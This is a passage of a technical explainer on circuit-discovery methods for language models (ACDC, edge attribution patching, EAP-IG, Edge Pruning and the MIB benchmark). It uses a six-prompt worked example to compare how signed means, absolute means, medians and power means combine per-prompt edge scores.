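ACDC can also use the average logit difference in place of KL, and the two can lead to different graphs from the same prompts. To see this in the six-prompt example, suppose that "Mary" and "John" are the only possible outputs, and that the full model has a logit difference of 3.5 on every prompt. Deleting one edge at a time from the full graph gives:

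| Edge | Average fall in logit difference | Average KL |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.85 | 0.0137 |
| *b* | 0 | 0.0095 |
| *c* | 0.4 | 0.0059 |
| *d* | 0.35 | 0.0044 |
| *e* | 0.5 | 0.0594 |
| *f* | 0.3 | 0.0014 |

Deleting edge *b* lowers the logit difference to 2.7 under template A and raises it to 4.3 under template B. The average stays at 3.5, so ACDC deletes the edge when it tests the average logit difference. KL is positive under both templates, at 0.012 and 0.007, because the output differs from the full model's. Edge *b* therefore ranks third by average KL instead of last.

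Averaging KL can also rank an edge with one large effect above an edge with many moderate ones, because KL grows roughly with the square of the change in the logits when that change is small. Edge *e* matters on only one prompt, but its average KL is more than four times that of edge *a*, which matters on all six.

A second difference concerns edges that make the right answer less likely on every prompt. Deleting such an edge raises the logit difference, so a test that keeps an edge only if deleting it lowers the logit difference will always delete it. In Conmy and colleagues' runs on IOI, those using logit difference never recovered the heads that make the right answer less likely, at any threshold. Those using KL recovered them only at a very low threshold, where the graph had 443 edges and included many heads that are not in the hand-made circuit.

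They also tried keeping the average logit difference close to the full model's by penalizing changes in either direction, but this was unstable. In one run of an early version that maximized the logit difference, the graph's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, while that of the circuit found by hand was about 3.55. Whenever the graph's value was too high, ACDC discarded components that it would have kept when the value was too low. Matching the average would not keep *b* in the graph anyway, because 2.7 on half the prompts and 4.3 on the other half average to 3.5.

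To compare the metrics, Conmy and colleagues measured how well ACDC recovered edges that earlier researchers had found by hand, using the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for perfect recovery and 0.5 for guessing. On IOI, ACDC scored 0.869 with KL and 0.589 with logit difference. On Greater-Than, it scored 0.853 with KL and 0.461 with the task's own metric, a difference in probabilities. The IOI data had only one template, so these scores provide little evidence about cancellation between templates. Conmy and colleagues also caution that the hand-made circuits probably contain errors.

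### The order of deletion

ACDC tests the *change* in KL, which can be negative on some prompts even though KL itself never is. The change also depends on which edges have already been removed. In the example, if the effects of edges on the logit difference are additive and *c* to *f* stay in place, deleting *a* alone raises KL by 0.0137 and deleting *b* alone raises it by 0.0095. Both increases are below a threshold *τ* of 0.015, so ACDC could remove either edge.

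If ACDC tests *a* first, it deletes *a*. Deleting *b* as well would then raise KL by an average of 0.056 under template A, but lower it by 0.013 under template B, where deleting *b* makes up for the loss of *a*. Averaged over all six prompts, KL would rise by 0.021, which is above the threshold, so *b* stays. If ACDC tests *b* first, it deletes *b*, the rise in KL from deleting *a* increases to 0.025, and *a* stays. The same prompts and threshold can therefore give a graph with either *a* or *b*, but not both, depending on which one ACDC tests first.

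The order in which ACDC tests edges affects the graph even with a single prompt. Conmy and colleagues built a toy transformer in which two heads feed an MLP block that computes a logical OR, so either head is enough to produce the output. ACDC removes the first head's edge because deleting it doesn't change the output. The second head's edge is then essential, so ACDC keeps it, and the resulting graph shows only one of the OR gate's two inputs.

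By default, Conmy and colleagues tested edges from later layers before those from earlier layers, and within a layer from the highest-numbered head to the lowest. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, but the reverse head order gave better results on a task of continuing repeated text, in a two-layer model with 305 edges. Running ACDC in a few different orders would show which edges depend on this choice, but each order requires a full run.

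### Where edge attribution patching takes the average

Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores all the edges in the intact model, so order plays no part. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, turned it into a method for finding circuits. They start from the exact effect of patching one edge on one prompt, *L*(*z*′) − *L*(*z*), with *z* and *z*′ again the edge's clean and corrupted values. Near *z*, a straight line approximates the loss:

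*L*(*z*′) ≈ *L*(*z*) + (*z*′ − *z*) · ∂*L*/∂*z*

Subtracting *L*(*z*) gives the usual edge score. A node's input is the sum of the values on its incoming edges, so a small change to any of those values has the same effect as making that change to the input. All the edges into a node therefore share one gradient, and a single backward pass computes the gradients for the whole graph.

Edge attribution patching gives one score per edge per prompt. For a dataset, Syed and colleagues average the scores over pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, sort the edges by size, and keep the top *k*.

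The paper leaves some doubt about whether they drop the signs before or after averaging. The two versions are:

- after: | (1/*n*) Σᵢ *s*(*k*, *i*) |
- before: (1/*n*) Σᵢ | *s*(*k*, *i*) |

Syed and colleagues define an "absolute attribution score" for one pair of prompts, then write that they always compute this score across a set of pairs and take the mean. Read literally, this means taking absolute values before averaging. But their plots of IOI edge scores include negative values, which an average of absolute values could not produce, so they must have kept the signs at least for the plots. Helpful edges get negative scores under their sign convention, so edges from the heads that copy the correct name mostly score below zero, and edges from the heads that suppress it mostly score above. The order matters for an edge like *b*, which scores 0 if the absolute value is taken after averaging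 and 0.8 if it is taken before.

The Head Importance Score for Pruning, an older method that Conmy and colleagues used for comparison, ranks components by a formula with the absolute value inside the sum over prompts, so it doesn't have this ambiguity. They note that, once adapted to corrupted activations, the method is the same as attribution patching except for that absolute value.

KL cannot serve as the metric for EAP. EAP takes the metric's gradient at the clean prompt with no edge patched, where the output is identical to the full model's and KL is zero. Since KL can't be negative, this point is a minimum, so the gradient is zero and every edge would score zero on every prompt. Syed and colleagues therefore used logit difference and other task-specific metrics, whose scores can cancel between prompts.

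Averaging over more prompts makes a score less noisy but does not correct the straight-line approximation. On a task of completing Python documentation in a small model, Syed and colleagues found that EAP scores were only weakly related to exact patching scores, with an *R*² of 0.27. EAP also overestimated the effects by about a factor of two. The approximation was worst for edges from the token embeddings, where the metric curves between the clean and corrupted values. If the curve bends the same way on most prompts, averaging will not remove the error.

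### The two averages in EAP-IG

The blended inputs of Hanna and colleagues are meant to deal with this curve. Their method adapts integrated gradients, a technique for measuring how much each part of an input affects a prediction, and is known as EAP-IG. With *m* steps, the score of an edge on one prompt is

*s* = (*z*′ − *z*) · (1/*m*) Σⱼ ∇*L*(*x*′ + (*j*/*m*)(*x* − *x*′)), for *j* = 1 to *m*

Here *x* and *x*′ are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts. The input is mostly corrupted at *j* = 1 and is the clean prompt at *j* = *m*. Setting *m* to 1 gives ordinary EAP.

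Suppose patching changes what edge *c* carries on prompt 1 by −1, and the gradients at five blends are −1.6, −1.2, −0.8, −0.4 and 0. The average gradient is −0.8, so the edge scores 0.8. EAP would use only the last gradient and give the edge a score of 0.

This average covers blends of the two prompts in a single pair, so a task-level score still requires the usual mean over pairs. Averaging over blends improves the estimate for each prompt but doesn't change how scores are combined across prompts. With 50 blends instead of 5, *b* would still score 0.8 on three prompts and −0.8 on the other three.

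EAP-IG can use KL as its loss because most of the blends differ from the clean prompt, so their KL gradients are not zero. Using KL kept *b*'s scores from cancelling in ACDC, but in EAP-IG they still have opposite signs under the two templates and cancel in a signed mean. A blended input has a lower logit difference than the clean prompt. Under template A, patching *b* lowers it further, which increases KL and gives *b* a positive score. Under template B, patching *b* raises the logit difference back toward its clean value, which reduces KL and gives *b* a negative score. Exact patching from the clean prompt would give *b* a positive KL on all six prompts.

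Hanna and colleagues tested the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small. The largest gaps between EAP and EAP-IG were on subject–verb agreement and on naming an object's category, such as "gems" for diamonds. On subject–verb agreement, EAP gave a low score to the edge from the input to the first MLP block, which is essential for that task. So many of the heads it chose had no incoming edges that pruning removed the whole circuit at 100 and 200 edges. On IOI, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when they used logit difference, while circuits from exact patching scores quickly passed 0.8.

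Results were similar for any *m* above 2. Averaging the gradients at the clean and corrupted prompts did as well as EAP-IG on every task except subject–verb agreement.

### Masks trained on the whole dataset

EAP and EAP-IG score every edge with all the others intact, so they can't detect that two edges back each other up. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, instead choose all the edges together. They give each edge a mask *w* between 0 and 1 that blends its clean and corrupted activations:

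input to node *v* = Σᵤ [ *w*(*u*, *v*) · *z*(*u*) + (1 − *w*(*u*, *v*)) · *z*′(*u*) ]

The sum runs over the nodes *u* that feed *v*. A mask of 1 keeps the edge and a mask of 0 patches it fully. The model's own weights stay frozen, and gradient descent adjusts only the masks, to minimize

(1/*n*) Σᵢ KLᵢ(masked model)

while a penalty pushes the share of removed edges up to a target. At the end, the researchers round each mask to 0 or 1, for example at a threshold of 0.5. A second set of masks, on whole nodes, can remove many edges at once. Without it, training had trouble reaching very small circuits.

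The prompts are combined inside the training loss here, and no edge has a score on any one prompt.

 

Training weighs edges against each other. In the example, if the target size allows only one of *a* and *b*, removing *b* adds 0.0095 to the average KL and removing *a* adds 0.0137, so dropping *b* is better. ACDC would drop whichever of the two it tested first. But gradient descent may not find the best set of masks, and the loss is still an average, so an edge that matters on only a few prompts will stay if its effect there is large, as with *e*, and be removed if its effect is moderate.

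Bhaskar and colleagues compared Edge Pruning with ACDC and edge attribution patching (EAP) on indirect object identification (IOI) prompts from 30 templates. Each method kept about 3.4% of GPT-2 small's edges. With 200 prompts, EAP took 21 seconds, and its circuit had an average KL divergence of 3.47 from the full model. ACDC took more than five hours, and its circuit had a divergence of 0.92. Edge Pruning took 46 minutes, and its circuit had a divergence of 0.25. Guessing at random between the two names would give a divergence of about 0.69.

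With 100,000 prompts, Edge Pruning took 51 minutes and reached a KL divergence of 0.20, while EAP took almost three and a half hours and its KL divergence rose slightly to 3.78. EAP's poor result was therefore not due to a shortage of prompts. Edge Pruning's time hardly grew because it ran for a fixed number of training steps. Edge Pruning has an advantage in this comparison because it trains on KL divergence, but its circuits also had the best logit differences.

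### What each method could save

The methods differ in how much a researcher could still learn about single prompts:

| Method | What it averages over prompts | Cost | What one could save for each prompt | What remains after the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | rise in KL after each trial deletion | a run of the whole dataset for every edge | KL after each trial deletion | a list of edges |
| EAP | edge scores | two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt | the score of every edge | one score per edge |
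| EAP-IG | edge scores, each already averaged over *m* blends | about *m* times that of EAP | the score of every edge | one score per edge |
| Edge Pruning | training loss | one training run, with more GPU memory | KL of the finished circuit | one mask per edge, rounded to 0 or 1 |

ACDC tests each edge once, so the number of runs grows in proportion to the number of edges, as Bhaskar and colleagues state. Syed and colleagues instead describe its compute as growing exponentially with the number of nodes. Even proportional growth is prohibitive for a model like CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.88 million edges.

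EAP and EAP-IG compute separate scores for each prompt and lose this information only when the program adds the scores up. Prompts in the same batch do not affect each other, so one backward pass on their summed loss gives each prompt its own gradient. Saving every prompt's scores as 32-bit numbers would take about 130 megabytes for 1,000 prompts in GPT-2 small.

ACDC's per-prompt values are less useful, though they would be easy to save because Conmy and colleagues compute the metric on each prompt before averaging. Each value measures the effect of deleting an edge from a graph that ACDC has already pruned using averages over the whole dataset. If ACDC has already removed *a* because its average effect was small, the later values for prompt 1 describe a model without *a*. To get a graph for prompt 1, a researcher would have to run ACDC on that prompt alone.

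Edge Pruning keeps even less information about individual prompts. Testing the finished circuit on each prompt may reveal a group on which it performs badly, but not which edges those prompts needed. A mask value of 0.6 before rounding doesn't mean that the edge matters on 60% of prompts. Comparing groups of prompts requires a separate training run for each group. Bhaskar and colleagues did this for CodeLlama-13B on true-or-false logic problems, finding one circuit for prompts that gave instructions and another for prompts that gave worked examples. The circuits had 1,041 and 1,464 edges, with 653 in common. A single run on both kinds of prompt would have produced one circuit that didn't show this difference.

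### Standings on the MIB benchmark

The early comparisons between these methods are now mostly of historical interest, because they used different tasks and prompts, and because researchers now put less trust in agreement with hand-made circuits as a test. Syed and colleagues reported in 2023 that EAP recovered hand-made circuits better than ACDC overall across three tasks. In 2025, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*), a common benchmark with fixed prompts, fixed corrupted partners and a private test set. Its tasks are IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions.

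Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at a range of circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges upward, and plot it as a curve. The area under the curve is the circuit performance ratio (CPR), where higher is better. The area between the curve and 1 is the circuit-model distance (CMD), where 0 is best. A CPR above 1 means the circuits on average had a larger logit difference than the full model, which a method can achieve by leaving out edges that reduce this difference. Faithfulness above 1 increases CMD, so CMD is the better metric for explaining what the model does.

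In the first results, attribution methods and trained masks did best. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, reported the results of a competition on the benchmark in November 2025, with eight new methods from three teams. These are the scores of the leading entries and two older methods on the three combinations of model and task that all four covered with both measures:

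| Method | CPR: IOI, GPT-2 | CPR: IOI, Qwen-2.5 | CPR: multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | CMD: IOI, GPT-2 | CMD: IOI, Qwen-2.5 | CMD: multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Sign-filtered EAP-IG | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

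The hybrid ensemble by Mondorf and colleagues had the strongest CPR scores. For each edge, it averages the scores from EAP, two versions of EAP-IG, and an Edge Pruning run that starts from EAP-IG scores. Each method first combines the prompts, and the ensemble then averages across methods.

Nikankin and colleagues entered the sign-filtered version of EAP-IG, which Arad and colleagues single out for its CMD scores. It recomputes edge scores on resampled sets of prompts, discards edges whose sign is inconsistent, and uses a different procedure to select from the remaining edges. Its lead over plain EAP-IG is small, and it did much worse on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 8B, with a CMD of 0.45 against 0.14. The results do not include ACDC. The leaderboard has stayed open to new entries since.

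The sign filter would remove edge *b*, whose average is positive in a sample with more template A prompts and negative in one with more template B prompts. Removing it may make the circuit more stable, but the edge affects the output on all six prompts. The filter also requires either saving per-prompt scores or scoring the prompts again for every resample.

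## Signed means, absolute means, medians and power means

The formula of Syed and colleagues can be read two ways, with the absolute value taken either outside the average or inside it. The two readings give different scores to any edge that helps on some prompts and hurts on others.

### The size of the mean and the mean of the sizes

Researchers who use the signed mean usually rank edges by its absolute value. The absolute mean instead takes the absolute value of each score before averaging. The absolute value of the signed mean never exceeds the absolute mean, because an edge's score *sᵢ* on any prompt satisfies −|*sᵢ*| ≤ *sᵢ* ≤ |*sᵢ*|, and summing over prompts gives −Σ|*sᵢ*| ≤ Σ*sᵢ* ≤ Σ|*sᵢ*|. The two are equal only when no two scores have opposite signs.

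If the scores are exact, the signed mean is the fall in average performance from patching the edge on every prompt. Méloux and colleagues define an edge's importance for a task this way, as the expected value of its effect on one prompt, and note that the scores could be combined in other ways. The absolute mean measures how far patching the edge moves the metric on average, in either direction.

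The signed mean is the more common choice in circuit studies. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) uses it for edges. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of how protein language models detect repeated sequences, uses it for attention heads and MLP blocks. That study averages scores over 500 pairs of prompts and searches for the smallest circuit that reaches 85% faithfulness.

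For the six-prompt example, three rules give these results:

| Rule | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | *e* | *f* | Edges of size 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed mean | 0.85 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.3 | *a, e* |
| Absolute mean | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.3 | *a, b, e* |
| Median | 0.85 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.3 | *a* |

Taking absolute values before averaging changes only *b*, which moves from last place to second. Lowering the cutoff on the signed mean to 0.25 admits *f*, which is in none of the six pruned graphs, but still omits *b*.

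Omitting *b* is correct if the question is about average performance, because patching *b* on all six prompts leaves the average logit difference at 3.5, but it is a mistake if the graph is meant to show what the model computes. The absolute mean keeps *b* but gives it a score of 0.8, the same as an edge that helps by 0.8 on every prompt. A reader who sees only the absolute means would think *b* behaves like *a*.

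### The cancellation ratio

Comparing the two quantities shows how much of an edge's effect cancels. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, a Google DeepMind paper on attribution patching, define the cancellation ratio as

cancellation ratio = 1 − | Σᵢ *sᵢ* | / Σᵢ | *sᵢ* |

It is 0 if all the scores have the same sign and 1 if they cancel completely. In the example it is 1 for *b* and 0 for every other edge.

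Kramár and colleagues computed this ratio for heads and neurons on IOI prompts, in models of several sizes, and reported that effects frequently cancel across prompts. Their 120 pairs of prompts all used one template, filled in with every ordered choice of three names from a list of six. Only the names differed from one pair to the next, so changing the names was enough to change the sign of some effects.

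The ratio depends on which prompts the researcher chose. With three prompts from each template, *b* has a signed mean of 0. With four from template A and two from template B, it has a signed mean of 0.27 and a cancellation ratio of 0.67. With five from A and one from B, the signed mean is 0.53, which passes the cutoff of 0.5. The edge has the same effect under each template in all three cases, so whether it enters the graph depends on the mix of prompts.

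A high cancellation ratio can also come from noise. If an edge's scores are random draws from a normal distribution centered on zero, the signed mean is typically about 1/√*n* times the absolute mean, ignoring its sign. The cancellation ratio would then be about 0.59 for 6 prompts, 0.9 for 100 and 0.97 for 1,000. An edge whose sign flips between templates could have any of these ratios too, so the researcher has to check the signs to tell the two apart. Within each template, *b*'s scores have the same sign, so splitting the prompts by template would recover it, whereas random signs would be mixed in both groups.

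Computing the ratio requires only two running totals per edge, one of the scores and one of their absolute values. The program must take the absolute value of each prompt's score before summing a batch, because signs that cancel in the sum cannot be restored. The two totals let a researcher tell *b* from an edge that scored zero on every prompt, even after discarding the rows of the table.

### How absolute averaging came from network pruning

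Dropping the sign of each prompt's score before combining the scores is older than circuit discovery. It comes from research on making neural networks smaller by deleting parts without losing accuracy.

In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) wanted to remove whole feature maps, each the output of one filter over an image, from image-recognition networks. They estimated the effect of removing a map by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the loss, which is the estimate attribution patching uses when the replacement value is zero. They averaged this product over positions within an image with its signs kept, took the absolute value, and then averaged over images. Effects could therefore cancel within an image but not between images.

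Their reason was that the signed mean carries little information in a trained network. Training stops when small changes to the network no longer reduce the average loss, so the gradients of the loss average out to about zero over the training data. Individual gradients can still be large. If *y* is the estimate on one example and follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation *σ*, then

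average of |*y*| = *σ* √(2/π) ≈ 0.8 *σ*

The absolute mean measures how much the estimate varies between examples, and Molchanov and colleagues found it more useful than the signed mean for choosing what to prune.

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, applied the idea to attention heads. They gave each head *h* a mask *ξ*, set to 1 to keep the head and 0 to remove it, and defined its importance as

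*I*(*h*) = average over *x* of | ∂*L*(*x*)/∂*ξ* | = average over *x* of | Att(*x*) · ∂*L*(*x*)/∂Att(*x*) |

where *L*(*x*) is the loss on example *x* and Att(*x*) is the head's output. This is the Head Importance Score for Pruning that Conmy and colleagues later compared with ACDC. Michel and colleagues call the absolute value "crucial", because without it examples with large positive and negative contributions would cancel, and they note that the formula is equivalent to that of Molchanov and colleagues.

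A head's output is proportional to the weights of its output matrix, so changing its mask variable *ξ* slightly has the same effect as rescaling those weights. At a minimum of the training loss, rescaling any weights slightly has no effect on the average loss. The signed mean of ∂*L*/∂*ξ* over the training data would therefore be close to zero for every head, including the most important ones.

That argument does not apply to most circuit studies. They measure a logit difference on a narrow set of prompts, and training did not minimize that quantity on those prompts, so there is no general reason for the signed mean to be zero. In the example, it is zero for one edge out of six.

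Pruning also has a different aim from explanation. Michel and colleagues removed up to 20% of the heads of a translation model and 40% of the heads of BERT, a language model from Google, starting with the least important, with no noticeable loss of performance. Whether a head helps or hurts doesn't much matter for pruning, as long as the removed heads do little of either. But removing heads one at a time from the translation model's encoder made a statistically significant difference for only 8 of 96 heads, and for four of those the translations improved. An absolute score would count heads like these four as important without showing that they hurt the translations, which someone explaining the model needs to know.

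### Absolute means as a first screen

Kramár and colleagues brought absolute averaging into attribution patching for language models. They define a component's true contribution as the absolute value of its average effect, but they estimate it by averaging the absolute values of the attribution scores. They say that they follow Syed and colleagues in this, so they read that paper as dropping the signs before averaging.

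The switch makes sense given how they use the scores. They rank all components by the fast estimate, then measure the real effect of each by exact patching, starting at the top of the list. If a component ranks too high, the exact measurement corrects the mistake after a few extra runs of the model, but a component that ranks too low may never be measured exactly. The mean of the sizes is at least as large as the size of the mean, so it can overstate a component's average effect but not understate it, apart from errors in the individual estimates. The paper doesn't establish how much this choice helped, because a proper test was beyond its scope.

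Most circuit studies rank the edges by attribution score and keep those at the top of the list, with no second stage to remove an edge that ranked too high. A rule that is safe for screening is therefore riskier in these studies, because it determines the final graph.

Absolute averaging over prompts also cannot correct a score that was already too small on each prompt. Kramár and colleagues describe how this can happen when a component's direct effect on the output, through the residual stream, nearly cancels its indirect effect, through later layers. A small error in the gradient estimate of the indirect effect can then make the estimated total many times smaller than the true one. To fix this, they run one backward pass per layer instead of a single pass, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Blocking a layer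 that carries part of the indirect effect breaks the near-cancellation and reveals the component.

### Noise in the absolute mean

In pruning, 0.8 *σ* measures importance, because a component whose effect varies a lot between examples is doing something on each of them. But when a task-level graph is built from approximate scores, part of that variation is estimation error, and the absolute mean includes that error in the component's measured effect.

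Suppose an edge has no effect, but its estimated scores have a standard deviation of 0.5. Its absolute mean settles at about 0.4, and more prompts don't reduce it. That is equal to *c* and more than *f*, which makes a real contribution of 0.3 on every prompt. Its signed mean does shrink with more prompts, to a typical size of 0.04 with 100 prompts and 0.013 with 1,000.

The absolute mean inflates weak edges more than strong ones. If the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of half the mean, which Méloux and colleagues found to be common for exact scores, the absolute mean exceeds the signed mean by less than 1%. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the excess is 17%, and edge attribution patching scores often vary more than that. But for a weak edge with a true mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the absolute mean is 0.41, about four times the true mean.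 The strongest edges therefore keep roughly their correct ranks, while near the cutoff noisy edges displace weak, steady ones.

Dropping signs can also make the circuit behind a single prediction appear larger. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small and split the logit of each predicted token into contributions from 46,080 components (MLP neurons and single channels of attention heads). When components were ranked by contribution, a median of 53 were enough to reach 90% of the net total, while reaching 90% of the sum of absolute contributions took 23,971. Contributions against the predicted token added up to twenty times the net total, and most came from components that each contributed very little.

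Oskin also removed the top 4, 16 and 64 components and divided the fall in the predicted token's logit by the average change in all the other logits. Ranking by signed contribution gave ratios of 3.6, 5.1 and 5.5. Ranking by absolute contribution gave 2.0, 2.9 and 3.2, because it also picked components that opposed the prediction, and removing those can raise the logit. The test favours signed ranking because it counts only a fall in the logit as success, so these results are not evidence against keeping opposing edges, as Hanna and colleagues do.

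Discarding the size of an effect is no safer than discarding its direction. *Beyond Patching* (2026) ranked the 144 heads of GPT-2 small on six tasks using gradients from clean prompts alone. One ranking used only how consistent the gradients' directions were across prompts. On four tasks, it did no better than a random ranking at most circuit sizes, and sometimes did worse. Another used only the gradients' magnitude and performed close to random. A third used singular value decomposition, which finds the directions that a set of vectors has in common, and did about as well as edge attribution patching. The gradients are vectors rather than single scores, so the experiment doesn't test the averaging rules directly. But it suggests that the prompts share structure that is lost when each prompt's gradients are reduced to a single direction or size and then averaged.

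### The median

One extreme prompt can dominate either kind of mean, as prompt 6 does for edge *e*. The median, the middle value when the scores are in order, is 0 for *e* and would stay 0 even if prompt 6's score were 300.

A drawback of the median is that it can erase mechanisms that only a minority of the prompts use. Suppose a task has three equally common templates, each with its own edges for detecting the repeated name. Each of those edges scores zero on two thirds of the prompts, so its median is zero, and the combined graph keeps only the edges that the templates share. The graph would show the model copying a name without showing how the model chose it.

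Edges *c* and *d* avoid this only because the example has equal numbers of prompts from each template. The scores of *c* are 0, 0, 0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8, so its median is 0.4 by the usual convention of taking the midpoint of the middle two, although no prompt has that score. Adding one more prompt from template B lowers the median of *c* to 0 and raises that of *d* from 0.35 to 0.7. The same prompt would lower the signed mean of *c* only from 0.4 to 0.34.

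Like the signed mean, the median gives *b* a value of 0, because half of *b*'s scores are 0.8 and half are −0.8. Taking the median of the absolute values instead gives *b* a value of 0.8 and leaves the other edges' medians unchanged, so a cutoff of 0.5 returns {*a*, *b*}.

With an odd number of prompts, an edge's median absolute score reaches the cutoff exactly when more than half of its absolute scores do. Thresholding this median therefore gives the same result as pruning each prompt's graph at that cutoff and taking a majority vote. Using the median of the signed scores adds the requirement that the scores in the majority have the same sign. A median also has no simple meaning as an intervention. Patching an edge changes average performance by the signed mean of its exact scores, but it does not generally change median performance by the median score.

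Méloux and colleagues treat the choice between mean and median as one of several settings that researchers should vary to check whether they still get the same circuit.

### Power means in *Circuit-Diff*

Power means are averages with an adjustable exponent. They fall between the median, which ignores a rare large effect, and the mean, which such an effect can dominate. *Circuit-Diff* uses two power means to combine graphs from different phrasings of a fact.

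Its basic method is to edit one fact inside a model, such as moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, and to compare the attribution graphs before and after. A feature's score at one position is the change in its influence on the answer, multiplied by how far its activation moved, both without signs. To pool several phrasings of the fact, the procedure is:

1. On each prompt, add up the feature's scores over all token positions, which gives one score per feature.
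2. Divide that score by the prompt's median.
3. Record whether the feature's activation rose or fell overall. Discard any feature that rose on some prompts and fell on others.
4. Combine the remaining scores with a power mean.

For an exponent *ρ*, the power mean is

*M* = ( (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*sᵢ*|^*ρ* )^(1/*ρ*)

An exponent of 1 gives the absolute mean. *Circuit-Diff* uses an exponent of 1/2 for a score called breadth and an exponent of 2 for a score called peak. Applied directly to the sizes of the scores in the worked example, without steps 2 and 3, they give:

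| Exponent | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | *e* | *f* | Edges of size 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (breadth) | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.3 | *a, b* |
| 1 (absolute mean) | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.3 | *a, b, e* |
| 2 (peak) | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 1.22 | 0.3 | *a, b, c, e* |

Edge *f* scores 0.3 on every prompt, so its power mean is 0.3 for any exponent. The power mean of edge *e* ranges from 0.08, the lowest value in its row, to 1.22, the highest. The two means are equal at an exponent of about 0.78.

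If an edge scores *v* on a share *q* of the prompts and zero on the rest, its power mean with exponent *ρ* is *v* · *q*^(1/*ρ*). An exponent of 1/2 multiplies *v* by *q*², so an edge active on half the prompts keeps a quarter of its size and one active on a sixth keeps a thirty-sixth. An exponent of 2 multiplies *v* by √*q*, so the same edges keep 71% and 41%. Choosing an exponent therefore means deciding how much to penalize an edge for being rare. Researchers cannot determine this from the data, because it depends on whether they want only the common core of the task or also the special cases.

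Every power mean drops the signs, so noise accumulates as it does in the absolute mean. Step 3 guards against this, but it is strict, because it removes a feature if even one phrasing gives it the opposite sign. If a real feature has a 5% chance of getting the wrong sign on any one prompt, independently of the others, 20 phrasings would eliminate it 64% of the time. Adding prompts makes the filter harsher, even though it normally makes an estimate more reliable. The sign filter in the BlackboxNLP competition was more forgiving because it compared averages over resampled sets of prompts, and one odd prompt rarely changes the sign of an average.

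If step 3 were applied to edge scores, it would discard *b*. But *Circuit-Diff* records the direction in which a feature's activity changed, not whether the feature helped the right answer. A filter based on what *b* does would keep it, because *b* does the same thing on all six prompts.

The released code includes the pooling tool, but the paper does not evaluate it, so it is still unclear whether selecting for breadth or for peak gives better features.

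### Scaling the prompts before averaging

All these rules weight prompts equally only if the scores are on the same scale. If the model has a logit difference of 6 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, edges on the first prompt will tend to have much larger scores, and the average will mostly reflect the first prompt.

One remedy is to express each score as a share of the total effect on its prompt:

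scaled score = *s* / (metric on the clean prompt − metric on the corrupted prompt)

*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) does this to compare how models handle arithmetic written in numerals and in words. It rescales the model's preference between two answers to be 1 on the original prompt and 0 on a partner prompt with the sign flipped. It then averages each MLP neuron's score over the items in each format and takes the top 1% of neurons as the circuit for numerals.

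Scaling can reverse a ranking. Suppose one edge scores 1.2 on the prompt with a logit difference of 6 and 0.1 on the prompt with 0.5, and another scores 0.3 on both. If both corrupted prompts have a logit difference of zero, then:

| Edge | Raw scores | Raw mean | Scaled scores | Scaled mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.2, 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Second | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.05, 0.6 | 0.325 |

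The first edge carries a fifth of the effect on each prompt, which is hard to see from the raw scores. The second edge moves ahead only because of the prompt on which the model barely distinguishes the answers. If its score of 0.3 on that prompt is estimation error, dividing by 0.5 doubles it. Scaling stops the prompts on which the model is confident from dominating the average, but lets those on which it is uncertain dominate instead.

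The arithmetic study drops items on which the model gives the same answer to both prompts, where the total effect would be zero or close to it. It also bases the preference on the model's own answers rather than the correct ones, which should prevent the denominator from going negative on items the model gets wrong. A negative denominator would reverse the sign of every score on that prompt. Items with small positive denominators can remain, and requiring a minimum total effect would be a simple way to exclude them. Wu and colleagues had the same problem when they measured faithfulness, which is also a ratio, on single prompts. The worst values tended to come from prompts on which the full model's effect was small.

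Dividing each prompt's scores by their median size, as *Circuit-Diff* does, avoids using the metric. It corrects for prompts on which every feature has a large score, but it does little to reduce a single extreme score, because one large value hardly moves a median. In the worked example, the median size on prompt 6 is 0.75, so *e* gets a scaled score of 4 there and stays ahead of *f* when averaged over all six prompts, with 0.67 against 0.54. Dividing by the sum of the sizes on each prompt instead puts *f* ahead, with 0.101 against 0.089, because *e* accounts for more than half of the total on prompt 6. The median also depends on how many weak features a graph contains, so two prompts with identical strong features will be scaled differently if pruning leaves more weak features in one graph than in the other.

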